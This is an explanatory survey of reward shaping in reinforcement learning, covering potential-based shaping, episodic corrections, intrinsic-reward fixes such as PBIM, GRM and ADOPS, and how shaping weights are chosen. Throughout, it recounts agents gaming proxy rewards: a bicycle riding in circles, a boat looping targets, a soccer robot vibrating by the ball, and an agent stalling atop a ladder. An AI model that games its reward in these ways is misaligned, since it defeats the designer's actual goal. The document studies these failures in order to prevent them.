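# Reward-shaping terms in reinforcement learning and whether they drift from the intended objective

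## What shaping terms are and what it means for them to drift

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment (a game, a simulated robot, a real machine), receives numbers called rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. In many tasks the rewards that matter come rarely, so designers add extra ones, called shaping terms, for things like getting closer to the goal or reaching a place the agent has not seen before. Shaping terms can help the agent learn tasks it otherwise could not, but they can also lead it to collect the extra rewards without completing the task. Much of the research on shaping is about keeping the benefit while preventing this failure.

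### The basic vocabulary

A state describes the agent's situation at one moment, such as the lean of a bicycle and the angle of its handlebars. An action is a move the agent can make in that state. A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward.

The return from step t is the sum of the rewards from that step onward, with later rewards counting for less:

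G_t = R_t + γR_{t+1} + γ²R_{t+2} + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much future rewards count. A reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its full value at γ = 0.99 and 90% at γ = 0.999. The best policy has the highest expected return, which is the discounted sum of rewards. The task return includes only the rewards that represent the task itself, and it is the sole measure of the agent's performance.

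Modern agents usually store the policy in a neural network with parameters θ. Policy-gradient methods run the current policy, compute the return that followed each action, and shift θ so that actions with better-than-expected returns become more probable. They shift θ in the direction of the average of A_t ∇log π(a_t | s_t), where A_t is the return after the action minus the expected return.

That formula also shows why learning is slow when rewards are rare. Suppose a robot must pick the right one of four moves at each of 20 steps, and receives a reward of 1 only at the end, if it succeeds. Random behaviour succeeds about once in 1.1 trillion attempts. Until the first success, every return and every A_t is zero, so the update is zero too. Even after a success, the agent has only one number for judging all 20 actions.

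### The combined reward

Shaping changes the reward the agent trains on to

r = R + βF

where R is the task reward, F is the shaping term and β is the shaping weight, a number that sets how much F counts. Training uses r, but the agent is still judged on R. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of methods that revise F during training, builds its theory on two questions about this mismatch: whether a solution to the altered problem also solves the original, and whether the altered problem is any easier to learn.

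The oldest kind of F is a progress bonus that a designer writes by hand. The program measures the distance to the goal before and after each step and rewards the difference.

Other bonuses, called intrinsic rewards, depend on the agent's own state of learning (the task reward is then called extrinsic). *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) reviews the main types. A count-based bonus shrinks as the agent visits a state more often. When there are too many states to count, a statistical model of how familiar a state looks provides a substitute count. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) compresses each state into a list of features and predicts the next state's features from the current ones and the action. The bonus is half the squared distance between the predicted and actual features. Random network distillation (RND) feeds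 each state to a network with fixed random weights and to a second network trained to copy its output, and the bonus is the gap between the two outputs.

Intrinsic rewards shrink as the agent revisits the same states, because visit counts rise and predictions improve. Predictions don't improve where the environment is inherently random, which is known as the noisy-television problem. A handwritten progress bonus, by contrast, gives the same reward for the thousandth step toward the goal as for the first, so if the agent can collect it without doing the task, it can keep doing so throughout training.

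### The bicycle that rode in circles

The standard example of this is *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a goal a kilometre away. They used Sarsa(λ), an algorithm that estimates the return of each action from the agent's own rides and passes part of every correction back to earlier actions. Balancing alone was hard. In one run, the longest of the first 151 rides covered 7 metres. There was a strong case for a progress bonus because such a beginner would never reach the goal by chance.

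In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), quote their account, in which the bicycle circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Some later retellings, such as *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025), have the bicycle circling the goal instead. The mechanism is the same in both versions, but the original shows the problem more clearly because an agent circling its starting point makes no lasting progress.

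The agent gained from circling because it was rewarded for approaching the goal but not penalised for moving away. Suppose the bonus is proportional to the metres gained. On a circle with a 50-metre radius, half of each lap brings the bicycle about 100 metres closer to a distant goal and earns the bonus, and the other half takes it back without a penalty. Ten laps earn as much as the whole 1,000-metre ride to the goal, and the agent can ride any number of laps.

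Klassen illustrates the problem with a row of four states with the goal at the right-hand end. Every move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. If each move to the right also gives a bonus of 3, a step right nets +2 and a step back nets −1. Each round trip then nets +1, so moving back and forth forever yields more total reward than reaching the goal.

The same bonus can be harmless in one training set-up and ruinous in another, depending on its weight and the discount factor. With weight β, a round trip earns 3β − 2, which is positive only when β is above 2/3. At β = 0.5, the agent does best to ride straight to the goal. With β back at 1 and γ = 0.99, riding to the goal is still better, worth about 103 compared with about 51 for shuttling from the left end. At γ = 0.999, shuttling is worth about 501 and riding to the goal about 106.

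In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced well-known failures of this type to shaping terms that are not potential-based. A potential-based term equals the discounted change in a number assigned to each state, so moving back loses the reward that moving forward earned. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) recounts another classic failure, in which a soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand next to it and vibrate.

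### Four things that go by the name of drift

Drift is a growing gap between what the combined reward favours and what the task requires. A changed optimum, a detour, a runaway weight and a poor proxy all fit that description, but they need different remedies, and only some of them show up in the task return.

Drift can mean a **changed optimum**, where the best policy under r is not the best policy under R. In the bicycle example, circling was optimal under the reward the designers had specified, so more training would only have made the agent better at circling.

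A small shaping bonus can make the worst policy for a task optimal under the combined reward. Marklund and colleagues construct an environment with three states. The agent waits in a common state with reward 0, which it leaves with a small probability ε per step. It then enters a way-station with reward −1, where it can stay or move on to a goal with reward M, which sends it back to the common state. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, the best policy keeps cycling through the states and averages 0.97 per step. Adding a bonus of 2 at the way-station, one-fiftieth of the goal's reward, changes the reward there from −1 to +1. Cycling then averages 0.99 per step on the combined reward, while staying at the way-station forever averages 1.00. Staying is now optimal on the combined reward, although its average task reward is −1, the lowest any policy can get.

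Their theorem covers only this small environment. They expect, but have not proved, that the same problem occurs wherever high-reward states are hard to revisit and the low-reward states leading to them are easy to revisit. Many ordinary tasks fit this description, because an agent can usually finish a task only once.

If the task return is logged separately from the combined return, a changed optimum shows up as a combined return that climbs while the task return stalls or falls. The task return may not fall at first, though. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) warns that shaping can speed up learning while lowering the best performance the agent can ever reach, without the designer noticing. In that case the shaped agent is ahead of the unshaped one early in training, so a short comparison would favour the harmful bonus. One of the paper's examples is a penalty for changing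 lanes, which also discourages a car from moving away from a driver or pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

A shaping term causes a **detour** when the best policy is the same under r as under R, but the agent takes longer to find it or picks up bad habits on the way. Suppose we reverse the bonus in Klassen's row, so that each step left gains 3 and each step right loses 3. The bonuses cancel out over any round trip, and riding to the goal is still best. But an agent that has not yet found the reward of 100 receives +2 for every step away from the goal and −4 for every step towards it, so it will spend its early training at the left end of the row.

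That example is hypothetical rather than measured, and the theory is also incomplete. Bahrpeyma's question about solutions has firm answers for certain forms of F, but the question about ease of learning has only limited answers, each tied to a particular construction. Knowing that shaping preserves the best policy therefore doesn't tell us how soon the agent will reach it.

A detour appears in the task return as a learning curve that lags behind that of an unshaped run and later catches up. If training ends before the curves meet, the plot looks like that of a changed optimum. Distinguishing the two cases then requires a longer run or an argument about the form of the shaping term F.

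The weight β can drift to an extreme only if the algorithm learns it during training and nothing constrains it. ACWI, proposed by Nguyen and Nguyen, trains a small network to output a separate weight for each state, so that the weighted bonus correlates with the task return that follows. The method keeps the weight between a minimum and a maximum, and it penalizes the squared difference between log β(s) and the logarithm of a reference value. Nguyen and Nguyen give the danger of β "collapsing to extreme values" as one reason for the penalty.

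If the weight falls to its floor everywhere, the bonus nearly disappears and the agent explores as poorly as it would without one. If the weight rises to its ceiling, the bonus may outweigh R and change the optimum (in Klassen's row, any weight above 2/3 is enough). The task return reflects only these effects, and it can do so late. In a sparse task, the return may stay at zero for a long time with a weight at its floor, a weight at its ceiling, or a healthy run that has not yet had its first success. Whoever runs the training therefore has to plot β itself to see what the weight is doing.

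Finally, R may be a poor proxy for what the designers wanted, a problem that exists before anyone adds a shaping term. Marklund and colleagues describe a boat-race game in which the designers wanted fast laps but rewarded the agent for hitting targets along the course. The agent drove in circles, hitting the same targets without completing the lap.

The boat's and the bicycle's failures look the same from outside, but the bicycle's designers had a separate measure of success, reaching the goal, and the agent failed on it. If the target score is the task reward, the boat's task return went up throughout. A plot of that return cannot expose the fault, which lies in the task return itself. Detecting it takes a measure from outside the reward, such as a count of completed laps or a person watching the race. This also limits any method that adapts β to raise or track the task return. Such a method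 can at best follow R more faithfully, which makes things worse if R is the wrong target.

### Adding to the reward or replacing it

All of this assumes that the sum still includes R. Many current systems replace R with a substitute. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, people compare pairs of outputs, a model learns to predict their choices, and that model's score becomes the reward.

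Bahrpeyma strictly separates adding a term to the task reward R, which is shaping, from replacing R, because the proofs about shaping do not carry over to replacement. Policy invariance, the property that shaping leaves the set of best policies unchanged, relates a problem with reward R to one with reward R plus an added term. If R is replaced, the property is undefined unless an explicit construction links the substitute to R. Whatever the method is called, the same learned reward model counts as shaping if its score is added to a task reward and as replacement if its score is used alone.

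Some borderline methods spread a reward that arrives at the end of an episode over the steps that led to it. Others relabel a failed attempt as a success at whatever the agent did achieve. Neither kind adds a term to the reward, so the invariance theorems for shaping do not cover them directly.

Adding a term to the task reward does not guarantee safety. For example, an added progress bonus produces the shuttling in Klassen's row. But with an added term, the designer can reduce its weight to zero and check against a separate R, and neither may be possible when the reward is replaced.

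Marklund and colleagues show how a substitute reward can go wrong in the same way as a bonus. When people choose between short clips of behaviour, they tend to favour clips that end somewhere promising, even if nothing good has happened yet. The standard fitting method assumes that each choice depends only on the rewards within the clips. With unlimited data on single-step comparisons, it then produces a reward function equal to the value of each state (the expected future return from that state) plus a constant, so being about to succeed is rewarded as much as succeeding. In their three-state environment, an agent that maximises such a reward stays in the intermediate state.

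They find the same pattern in agents that Ibarz and colleagues trained in 2018 on Atari video games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge* the agent has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high at the top of the ladder, and the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

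## Choosing a shaping term that leaves the best policy unchanged

Potential-based shaping prevents loops like the bicycle's by making the agent pay for retreating. The designer assigns each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and a move from state s to state s' then earns

F = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

where γ is the task's own discount factor. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding this term leaves the set of best policies unchanged, whatever potentials the designer picks. A badly chosen potential can waste training time, but it cannot make the wrong behaviour optimal.

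### Why the bonuses cancel

Suppose the agent passes through the states s_0, s_1, s_2 and so on. Its discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + γ[γΦ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + γ²[γΦ(s_3) − Φ(s_2)] + …

The first bracket adds γΦ(s_1) and the second subtracts it. The second adds γ²Φ(s_2) and the third subtracts it. This kind of cancellation is known as telescoping, and after T steps it leaves only

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

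If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return from s_0 by the same amount, −Φ(s_0), so the ranking of policies stays the same. Klassen points out that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal. For example, a policy that falls 2 points short of the best on the combined reward also falls 2 points short on the task.

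In Klassen's row of four states, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 still give a step right a bonus of 3, but they now give a step left a penalty of 3. With the task reward of −1 per move, the total reward for a round trip is 2 − 4 = −2, the same as without shaping.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. The lecture notes *Inverse RL* state that if F is not potential-based, there is some environment and some task reward R for which no policy that is best under R + F is best under R. For example, suppose two actions lead to the same state, and F gives 1 for the first and 0 for the second. If the task reward is 0 for the first action and 0.5 for the second, the second is better for the task, but the first has the higher combined reward.

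By the converse, a shaping term that is not potential-based changes the best policy in at least one task, but that may not be the task the designer cares about. In Klassen's row, the one-sided bonus was harmless at a weight of 0.5, even though it is not potential-based. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 result by characterising all the reward changes that preserve the best policies in a given task. To use the changes that are not potential-based, the designer needs knowledge of the environment that is often unavailable, whereas potential-based terms preserve the best policies without it.

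The theorem does not determine which Φ to use. The ideal potential is V*(s), the best expected return from each state. With it, the best return on the combined reward is zero everywhere, and the agent can recognise a good action from its immediate reward. Nobody knows V* before training, so designers estimate it. Klassen describes a gridworld from the 1999 paper in which each step gives a reward of −1. A move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. A square 8 steps from the goal should take about 8/0.8 = 10 moves, so its potential is −10.

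In a second gridworld, the agent had to collect four flags in order and then go to the goal. The potential depended on how many of these five stages the agent had completed. After two flags, for instance, it was minus half the estimated number of steps for the whole task.

### Where an episode ends

The proof drops γ^T Φ(s_T) because it assumes that the agent runs forever. Most agents train in episodes that end, so the term remains. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that this term can reverse the agent's preferences. In the paper's example, the agent moves from a starting state with potential 0 to one of two final states. The first gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000, and the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With shaping, the first is worth 1,000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the state with no reward whenever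 γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to zero in whatever state the episode ends. The two final states are then worth 0 and 100 again. He had earlier suggested withholding the bonus on the last move, but that only moves the problem back one step, because the states just before the end can have the same lopsided potentials.

The remedy also applies to episodes that a time limit cuts short. The state where time runs out gets a potential of zero in that episode and keeps its usual potential in all others.

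This can produce odd-looking rewards. If the potential climbs to 50 just before the goal, the move that reaches the goal carries a shaping reward of −50, which cancels the 50 the agent received over earlier moves. A designer who removes that penalty because it seems to punish success brings back the leftover term. That term is harmless if every episode ends in the same state and there is no discounting, as in Klassen's row, but it can change the best policy if episodes can end in different states.

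### The potential as a first guess

Q-learning, a common algorithm, keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a) of the best return available after taking action a in state s. After each action, it moves Q(s, a) towards the reward received plus γ times the highest estimate in the next state.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two such learners. One starts with a table of zeros and receives potential-based bonuses, while the other receives no bonuses but starts with Φ(s) in every table entry for state s. He proved that if both experience the same moves, they make the same corrections throughout training.

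The first correction shows why. Suppose Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 1 and γ = 0.99, and the agent moves from A to B without any task reward. The first learner receives a bonus of 0.99 and its table has only zeros for B, so its error is 0.99. The second learner receives no bonus, but its table has a 1 for B, which is discounted to 0.99, so its error is also 0.99.

The two tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for all actions in a state. The learners therefore behave identically as long as they choose actions by comparing values within a state. Most standard rules do this, including always taking the highest-valued action, or usually taking it but occasionally moving at random. Wiewiora concludes that a designer who uses a table could skip the bonuses and fill the table with the potentials at the start.

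A fixed potential thus works like a first guess at each state's value, which experience then corrects. This equivalence holds for tabular and closely related methods. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming it holds for neural networks, where correcting one state's estimate also changes the estimates for others.

### Potentials that change during training

Designers often want the potential to improve as the agent learns, for instance by basing it on the agent's own value estimates. Some researchers thought that such a potential had to settle before the agent could. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that it need not. Their shaping term is

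F = γΦ(s', t') − Φ(s, t)

where t is the time at which the agent arrived in s and t' the time at which it arrived in s'. The sum telescopes as before, because the potential the agent gained on entering a state is the one it gives up on leaving. To demonstrate the result, they trained agents with random potentials that never stopped changing.

The proof requires the program to use the potential each state had when the agent arrived there. Suppose the agent moves from A to B when Φ(B) is 1 and receives a shaping reward of 0.99. Before it leaves, an update lowers Φ(B) to 0. If the program uses the old potential when the agent returns to A, the agent loses 1 a step later, which is worth 0.99 after discounting, so the round trip adds zero reward. If the program uses the new potential, the agent loses nothing on the return, and the round trip adds 0.99. It is easy to use the new potential by mistake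 when an agent learns from stored transitions.

Devlin and Kudenko also proved that Wiewiora's equivalence fails when the potential changes during training, because the initial Q-values can't include later changes. A changing potential, unlike initial Q-values, can therefore keep steering exploration throughout training.

Bahrpeyma adds that the guarantee applies to the original task if the potential depends only on time. But if the potential depends on the learner's internal quantities, such as its network parameters or current policy, the problem is well defined only when the state includes them. A result about that larger problem does not establish that the original task's best policies stay the same.

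With several agents, the theorem guarantees only that shaping preserves the Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies in which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. Grześ discusses a game where two agents can settle on an outcome worth 10 or one worth 9. Both remain equilibria with shaping, but shaping can affect which one the agents reach, so they may end up with the worse outcome even though the theorem holds.

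### What a weight does to the guarantee

Multiplying a potential-based shaping term F by a weight β leaves the best policy unchanged if β stays fixed and is the same in every state, because βF is also potential-based, with potential βΦ. This guarantee can fail when the weight varies between states, as it does in ACWI.

In the earlier two-state example, let Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 1 and γ = 0.99. Moving from A to B gives a bonus of 0.99. Moving back gives −1, discounted to −0.99 because it comes a step later, so the loop adds 0.99 − 0.99 = 0. If the shaping term is weighted by 2 in state A and 0.5 in state B, the move to B gives 1.98 and the move back gives a discounted −0.495, so each loop adds 1.485. An agent that loops forever collects about 74.6 in discounted bonuses. If the reward for finishing the task were 50, the agent would do better never to finish.

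The remedy is to put the weight inside the potential:

F = γβ(s')Φ(s') − β(s)Φ(s)

The weighted potentials are now 0 for A and 0.5 for B. Moving from A to B adds 0.495 to the return and moving back adds −0.495 after discounting, so the loop again adds zero. The agent now gains and loses the same weighted potential at B, whereas the earlier version used A's weight on arrival and B's weight on departure.

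A single weight that changes over time also breaks the cancellation, but the damage is limited. If the weight is β_1 on the way out and β_2 on the way back, the loop earns 0.99 × (β_1 − β_2). When the weight falls steadily from 1 to 0, these gains can't add up to more than the largest potential, because the weight's total fall is 1. Weights that differ between states have no such limit before discounting, since the agent can exploit the same difference every time it repeats the loop.

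Learned weights can also go inside the potential if the program uses the weight in effect at the time of each visit and Bahrpeyma's caveat about learner-dependent potentials does not apply. But this remedy only works for shaping terms that have a potential. Advice about actions usually has none, and neither do most intrinsic rewards.

### Advice about actions

Sometimes an expert wants to encourage an action, such as pushing a cart to the right when the pole on it leans right, rather than rate states. This is awkward to express with potentials. If the expert assigns the recommended action a potential of 1 in two neighbouring states, the agent earns no shaping reward (ignoring discounting) for following the advice as it moves between them.

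Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, proposed a way to convert any advice into potentials. The expert writes a reward function R†, and the agent learns a second table, Φ(s, a), of expected returns for the negated reward −R†. The shaping term is then

F = γΦ_{t+1}(s', a') − Φ_t(s, a)

where a' is the agent's next action. They showed that once Φ has settled, F equals R† on average. They also claimed that the method preserves the best policy.

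These two results cannot both hold in general. If F equals R† on average, the agent maximises R + R†, as if the designer had added the expert's reward directly. The error is in the proof's treatment of the term left over after telescoping. Harutyunyan and colleagues took this term to be −Φ_0(s, a), which vanishes if Φ starts at zero. But the agent chooses actions throughout training, and for a choice at time t the leftover term is −Φ_t(s, a), which uses the Φ learned so far. By then Φ is usually no longer zero, and it can differ between actions in the same state.

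Suppose an agent can either finish, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, or wait, which gives none. The expert's reward is 0.05 for each wait, and γ is 0.99. If the agent keeps waiting, Φ(wait) settles at −0.05/0.01 = −5. Each wait then adds a shaping reward of 0.99 × (−5) + 5 = 0.05, so waiting forever has a value of 5 and finishing has a value of 1. Adding the current Φ to these values before comparing them would change them to 0 for waiting and 1 for finishing, so the agent would correctly choose to finish. Adding the initial Φ, which is zero, would leave the values at 5 and 1, and the agent would still wait.

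Behboudian and colleagues later refuted the claim of invariance and proposed an alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES). Bahrpeyma groups their work with methods that recover the exact solution of the original task in the limit, for instance because the influence of the advice fades. He also notes that advice about actions stays sound only if it changes how the agent selects actions, not its reward.

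The original experiments looked encouraging, but they do not show that the converted advice leaves the best policy unchanged, because an agent can learn quickly in the first 100 episodes and still settle on the wrong policy later. On a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the far corner, the expert's reward encouraged every move right or down. An agent that received this reward directly got worse over 100 episodes because it found a loop, while an agent with the converted advice learned faster than one with no advice. The converted advice also did best at balancing a pole on a cart, but loops do little harm there because the task is to keep going for as long as possible.

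### Correcting intrinsic rewards

Novelty and curiosity bonuses depend on what the agent has already seen, so in general no fixed potential over states can reproduce them. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) introduced Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation (PBIM), a method that converts such bonuses into potential-based shaping terms. The agent collects its bonuses during the episode, and they are all subtracted at the last step. The potential at each step is the negative of the expected discounted sum of future bonuses.

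The amount subtracted at the end to cancel earlier bonuses has to grow to make up for discounting. At γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 received 100 steps before the end means subtracting about 2.7 on the last step. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes both the original method and a normalised version, in which the program also subtracts an estimate of the average bonus at every step. Above-average and below-average bonuses then partly offset each other, which tends to leave less to subtract at the end.

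PBIM requires that episodes end and that a bonus not depend on anything the agent does after receiving it. A program that assigns bonuses for earlier steps at the end of an episode can break the second condition.

Forbes and colleagues tested PBIM in two gridworlds. In DoorKey, the agent needs a key to open a door on the way to the goal, and in Cliff Walking, the shortest path runs along the edge of a cliff. PBIM kept the agent from settling on a suboptimal policy and could speed up training. Both environments are small and have short episodes, which makes it relatively easy to subtract the accumulated bonus at the end.

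*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* extends the idea to Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), which lets the designer choose when the agent repays each bonus. The corrected reward is

F'_t = F_t − Σ_{i≤t} γ^{i−t} m_{t,i} F_i

where m_{t,i} is the fraction of the bonus from step i that the agent repays at step t. The fractions for each bonus must add up to 1 by the end of the episode, and repayment can't start before the agent has received the bonus. PBIM without normalisation corresponds to repaying everything on the last step. If the agent instead repays a bonus of 1 on the next step, it costs only about 1.01.

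GRM includes all potential-based shaping functions, but like PBIM it applies only to episodic tasks. It also prevented the agent from settling on a suboptimal policy in the same two gridworlds.

Long episodes are harder to handle because the final deduction can become very large. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 received 1,000 steps before the end would require a deduction of about 23,000. Bahrpeyma reports that these corrections did no better than exploration without shaping in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with long stretches between rewards. One reason may be that a neural network would have difficulty learning from such large numbers.

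Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS) was more successful in that game, where it kept the benefit of the intrinsic rewards. It adjusts a bonus when the bonus would make a worse action look as good as a better one, and it doesn't require bonuses to cancel out by the end of an episode. To make these adjustments, it uses the agent's separate value estimates for the task reward and the intrinsic reward. If an action appears worse than the policy's average for the task, ADOPS lowers its bonus just enough to keep its combined value below the average. If the action appears at least as good as the average, ADOPS can raise its bonus so that the intrinsic rewards don't put it at a disadvantage.

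Suppose the expected task return from a state is 10 and the expected intrinsic return is 2, for a total of 12. An action with a task return of 9 earns a bonus of 3 and leads to a state whose intrinsic return is 1.98 after discounting. Its total is 13.98, so the agent would choose it even though it is worse for the task. ADOPS cuts the bonus to just under 1.02, so the total falls to just under 12. If the bonus had been 0.5, the total would have been below 12 without any correction, and ADOPS would not have changed it.

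ADOPS therefore does not need episodes, and the total bonus can depend on the agent's actions. Its guarantee assumes that training settles on stable policies, and in practice it relies on estimates that may be wrong. If the agent underestimates the task return of a good action, ADOPS may reduce that action's bonus and discourage the agent from trying it again. Before the agent has found any task reward, when exploration matters most, all its task estimates may be equal, and ADOPS then doesn't cut any bonuses.

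Lidayan and colleagues (2025) take a more general approach, which Bahrpeyma summarises. They treat the agent's knowledge as part of the state, in what they call a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP). The potential φ then depends on the agent's whole history h, and the shaping term is

F = γφ(h_t) − φ(h_{t−1})

A bonus is useful in this framework if it leads the agent to valuable information or to states the agent already has reason to think are valuable.

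The paper proves separate results for two settings. In meta-learning, where the aim is to find a learning algorithm that does well across many tasks, a shaping term of this form keeps the best algorithm optimal given its prior beliefs about the tasks. The paper also proves that this form is necessary.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the guarantee is only approximate. If the potential is bounded and never falls during training, the loss in task return from shaping eventually drops below any chosen threshold. For example, suppose the potential φ is the share of a building's rooms that the agent has visited at any point in training, and all episodes have the same length. Once the agent has visited 98% of the rooms, an episode can raise φ by at most 0.02, so the bonus has little influence. Early in training, the bonus can still pull the agent away from the task, and the guarantee doesn't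 limit how long this can last.

### What invariance does not guarantee

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy but doesn't help a policy-gradient agent find it if the agent uses complete returns. The shaping lowers both the return after an action and the expected return by Φ(s_t), so their difference A_t, which determines the update, stays the same. Even with a perfect potential, the robot that has to choose 20 correct moves in a row would still have A_t = 0 at every step until its first success. Shaping can help if the agent uses only the next few rewards and estimates the rest of the return, because the estimates may not yet reflect the potentials.

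A poor potential can slow down learners that do respond to shaping. Wiewiora points out that in tasks with a goal to reach, an agent whose initial values are too low may need a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the problem before it first finds the goal. If the initial values are too high and actions have predictable results, the number grows only polynomially, because each action the agent tries turns out worse than expected, which leads it to try everything. A potential works like a set of initial values, so a designer who sets it too low may cause the exponential growth.

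Even a perfect potential can cause difficulties. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, studied a 25-by-25 gridworld with the optimal value function V* as the potential. The best actions then have a shaped value of 0, and all others have negative values. If the agent's table of action values starts at zero, trying a best action leaves its estimate unchanged, so the agent can't tell it apart from untried actions. Starting the table slightly below zero solves this, because the estimate for the first best action the agent tries rises above the rest.

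Shifting the potential has the same effect. At γ = 0.99, lowering every potential by 1 adds 0.01 to the reward for each step except the last, where the potential stays at zero. This changes every policy's return by the same amount, so in theory the best policy stays the same. But a best action now earns slightly more than the initial value of zero, so the agent can recognise it immediately. Müller and Kudenko found that such a shift also improves learning with deep neural networks.

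Their advice to start low is compatible with Wiewiora's warning because the two assume potentials of different quality. The agent can safely stick with the first action that looks good when the potential is V*, but when the potential is a rough guess, that action may be wrong, and low initial values discourage the agent from trying others. A designer who doesn't know how good the potential is can't tell in advance which way to shift it.

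Some results show that shaping can speed up learning, but they apply to particular methods. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) cites a proof that certain forms of shaping make learning more efficient for agents that build a model of their environment. Bahrpeyma describes an analysis by Laud and DeJong (2003) based on the number of decisions between an action and an informative reward. When that number is small, learning time depends on the size of a critical region of the task rather than of the whole task.

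The invariance theorems also don't guarantee stable training. The returns that a neural network learns to estimate already change as the policy improves. If the potential changes too, the returns change for a second reason, and the network's estimates may lag behind them even though the best policy has not changed.

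## Setting the weight from measured task return

Most intrinsic rewards have no potential function, so a designer who uses one has to limit its influence through the shaping weight β. Nguyen and Nguyen note that designers usually fix β before training and tune it by hand. Other methods set β based on the task return measured while the agent trains. The methods that need the least compute choose among a few preset weights, while those that need the most require a complete training run to score each candidate.

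### How much a fixed weight matters

Lee and Chung, in *Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation with Decision Awareness* (2022), tested common intrinsic rewards on MiniGrid, a collection of small gridworlds with sparse rewards, and found that the results depended heavily on the ratio between the task reward and the intrinsic reward. Their method adjusts the weight during training to maximise the task return, and they report that it works stably across several hard MiniGrid tasks without separate tuning for each.

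In a master's thesis, *Meta-learning Adaptive Intrinsic Reward Weighting for Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Ziki (2025) tested 16 weights between 0.0001 and 1 on similar gridworlds, with ten training runs per weight. The bonus came from BYOL-Explore, a curiosity method based on prediction errors. The best weight was 0.01 in an empty room where the agent had to reach a goal, and 0.001 in a task where it had to fetch a key and unlock a door. Agents that used the empty room's weight in the key task did significantly worse than agents with no bonus. The reverse transfer did less damage. The key task's weight gave a lower average in the empty room, but the difference was not significant over 30 runs. Finding each weight took 160 training runs, and a designer could not have known from the tasks themselves which one to tune on.

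Atari games show the same sensitivity. In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 61 games with an RND bonus, using the single weight that worked best across games. Compared with agents trained only on the task reward, these agents had a "probability of improvement" of 0.49, where 0.5 means no overall difference. The bonus helped a great deal in games such as *Montezuma's Revenge* but did harm in others, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

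Chen and colleagues then varied the weight in a smaller set of games, and no value helped consistently. A bonus about as large as the task reward substantially improved results in *James Bond* but worsened them in *Yars' Revenge*. Researchers usually class *James Bond* as easy to explore, yet agents did better there with a large bonus than with a small one. A designer therefore can't infer the right weight from how hard a game seems to explore.

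Even with a fixed weight, the bonus's influence can change during training. If the average RND bonus falls from 1 to 0.01 as the agent grows familiar with its surroundings, the weighted bonus also falls a hundredfold. How quickly it falls depends on how fast the predictor network learns and may have little to do with progress on the task.

Many designers also lower β on a schedule, so that the agent explores first and concentrates on the task later. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Hybrid Intrinsic Reward Model* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses β_t = β_0(1 − κ)^t, where κ is a small decay rate. The weakness of this schedule is that β falls at the same rate whether or not the agent has found any reward. If the weight halves every 100,000 steps, after a million steps it is about a thousandth of its initial value, too small to help an agent that needs 1.5 million steps to reach its first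 success.

One remedy is to let the agent's returns control how fast the weight decays. In *An Evaluation Study of Intrinsic Motivation Techniques applied to Reinforcement Learning* (2022), such an adaptive decay beat a fixed weight on MiniGrid for both count-based and RND bonuses. The result still depended on how many rollouts the average return covered. With a window of 1,000 rollouts, the weight stayed higher and the agent explored more.

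### Letting a bandit choose the weight

A more direct approach is to pick several weights in advance, try them all, and favour whichever gives the highest task return. This is a multi-armed bandit problem, in which each weight is one option, or "arm". The program has to try the arms often enough to learn which is best without wasting too many episodes on the others.

*Never Give Up* (Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) provided the basis for this approach by training one agent with many weights at once. A single network takes a weight β from a list as input and estimates the value of each action under that weight. The list includes β = 0, so one policy pursues only the task reward while sharing the network and experience of the exploratory policies.

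The agent, NGU, needs this policy because its bonus never fades. The bonus is about 1/√n multiplied by a factor between 1 and 5. Here n is roughly the number of times the agent has been in similar states during the current episode, and the factor reflects how unfamiliar the state is over all of training. Since n starts again at zero in every episode, any policy with a positive weight keeps optimizing partly for the bonus.

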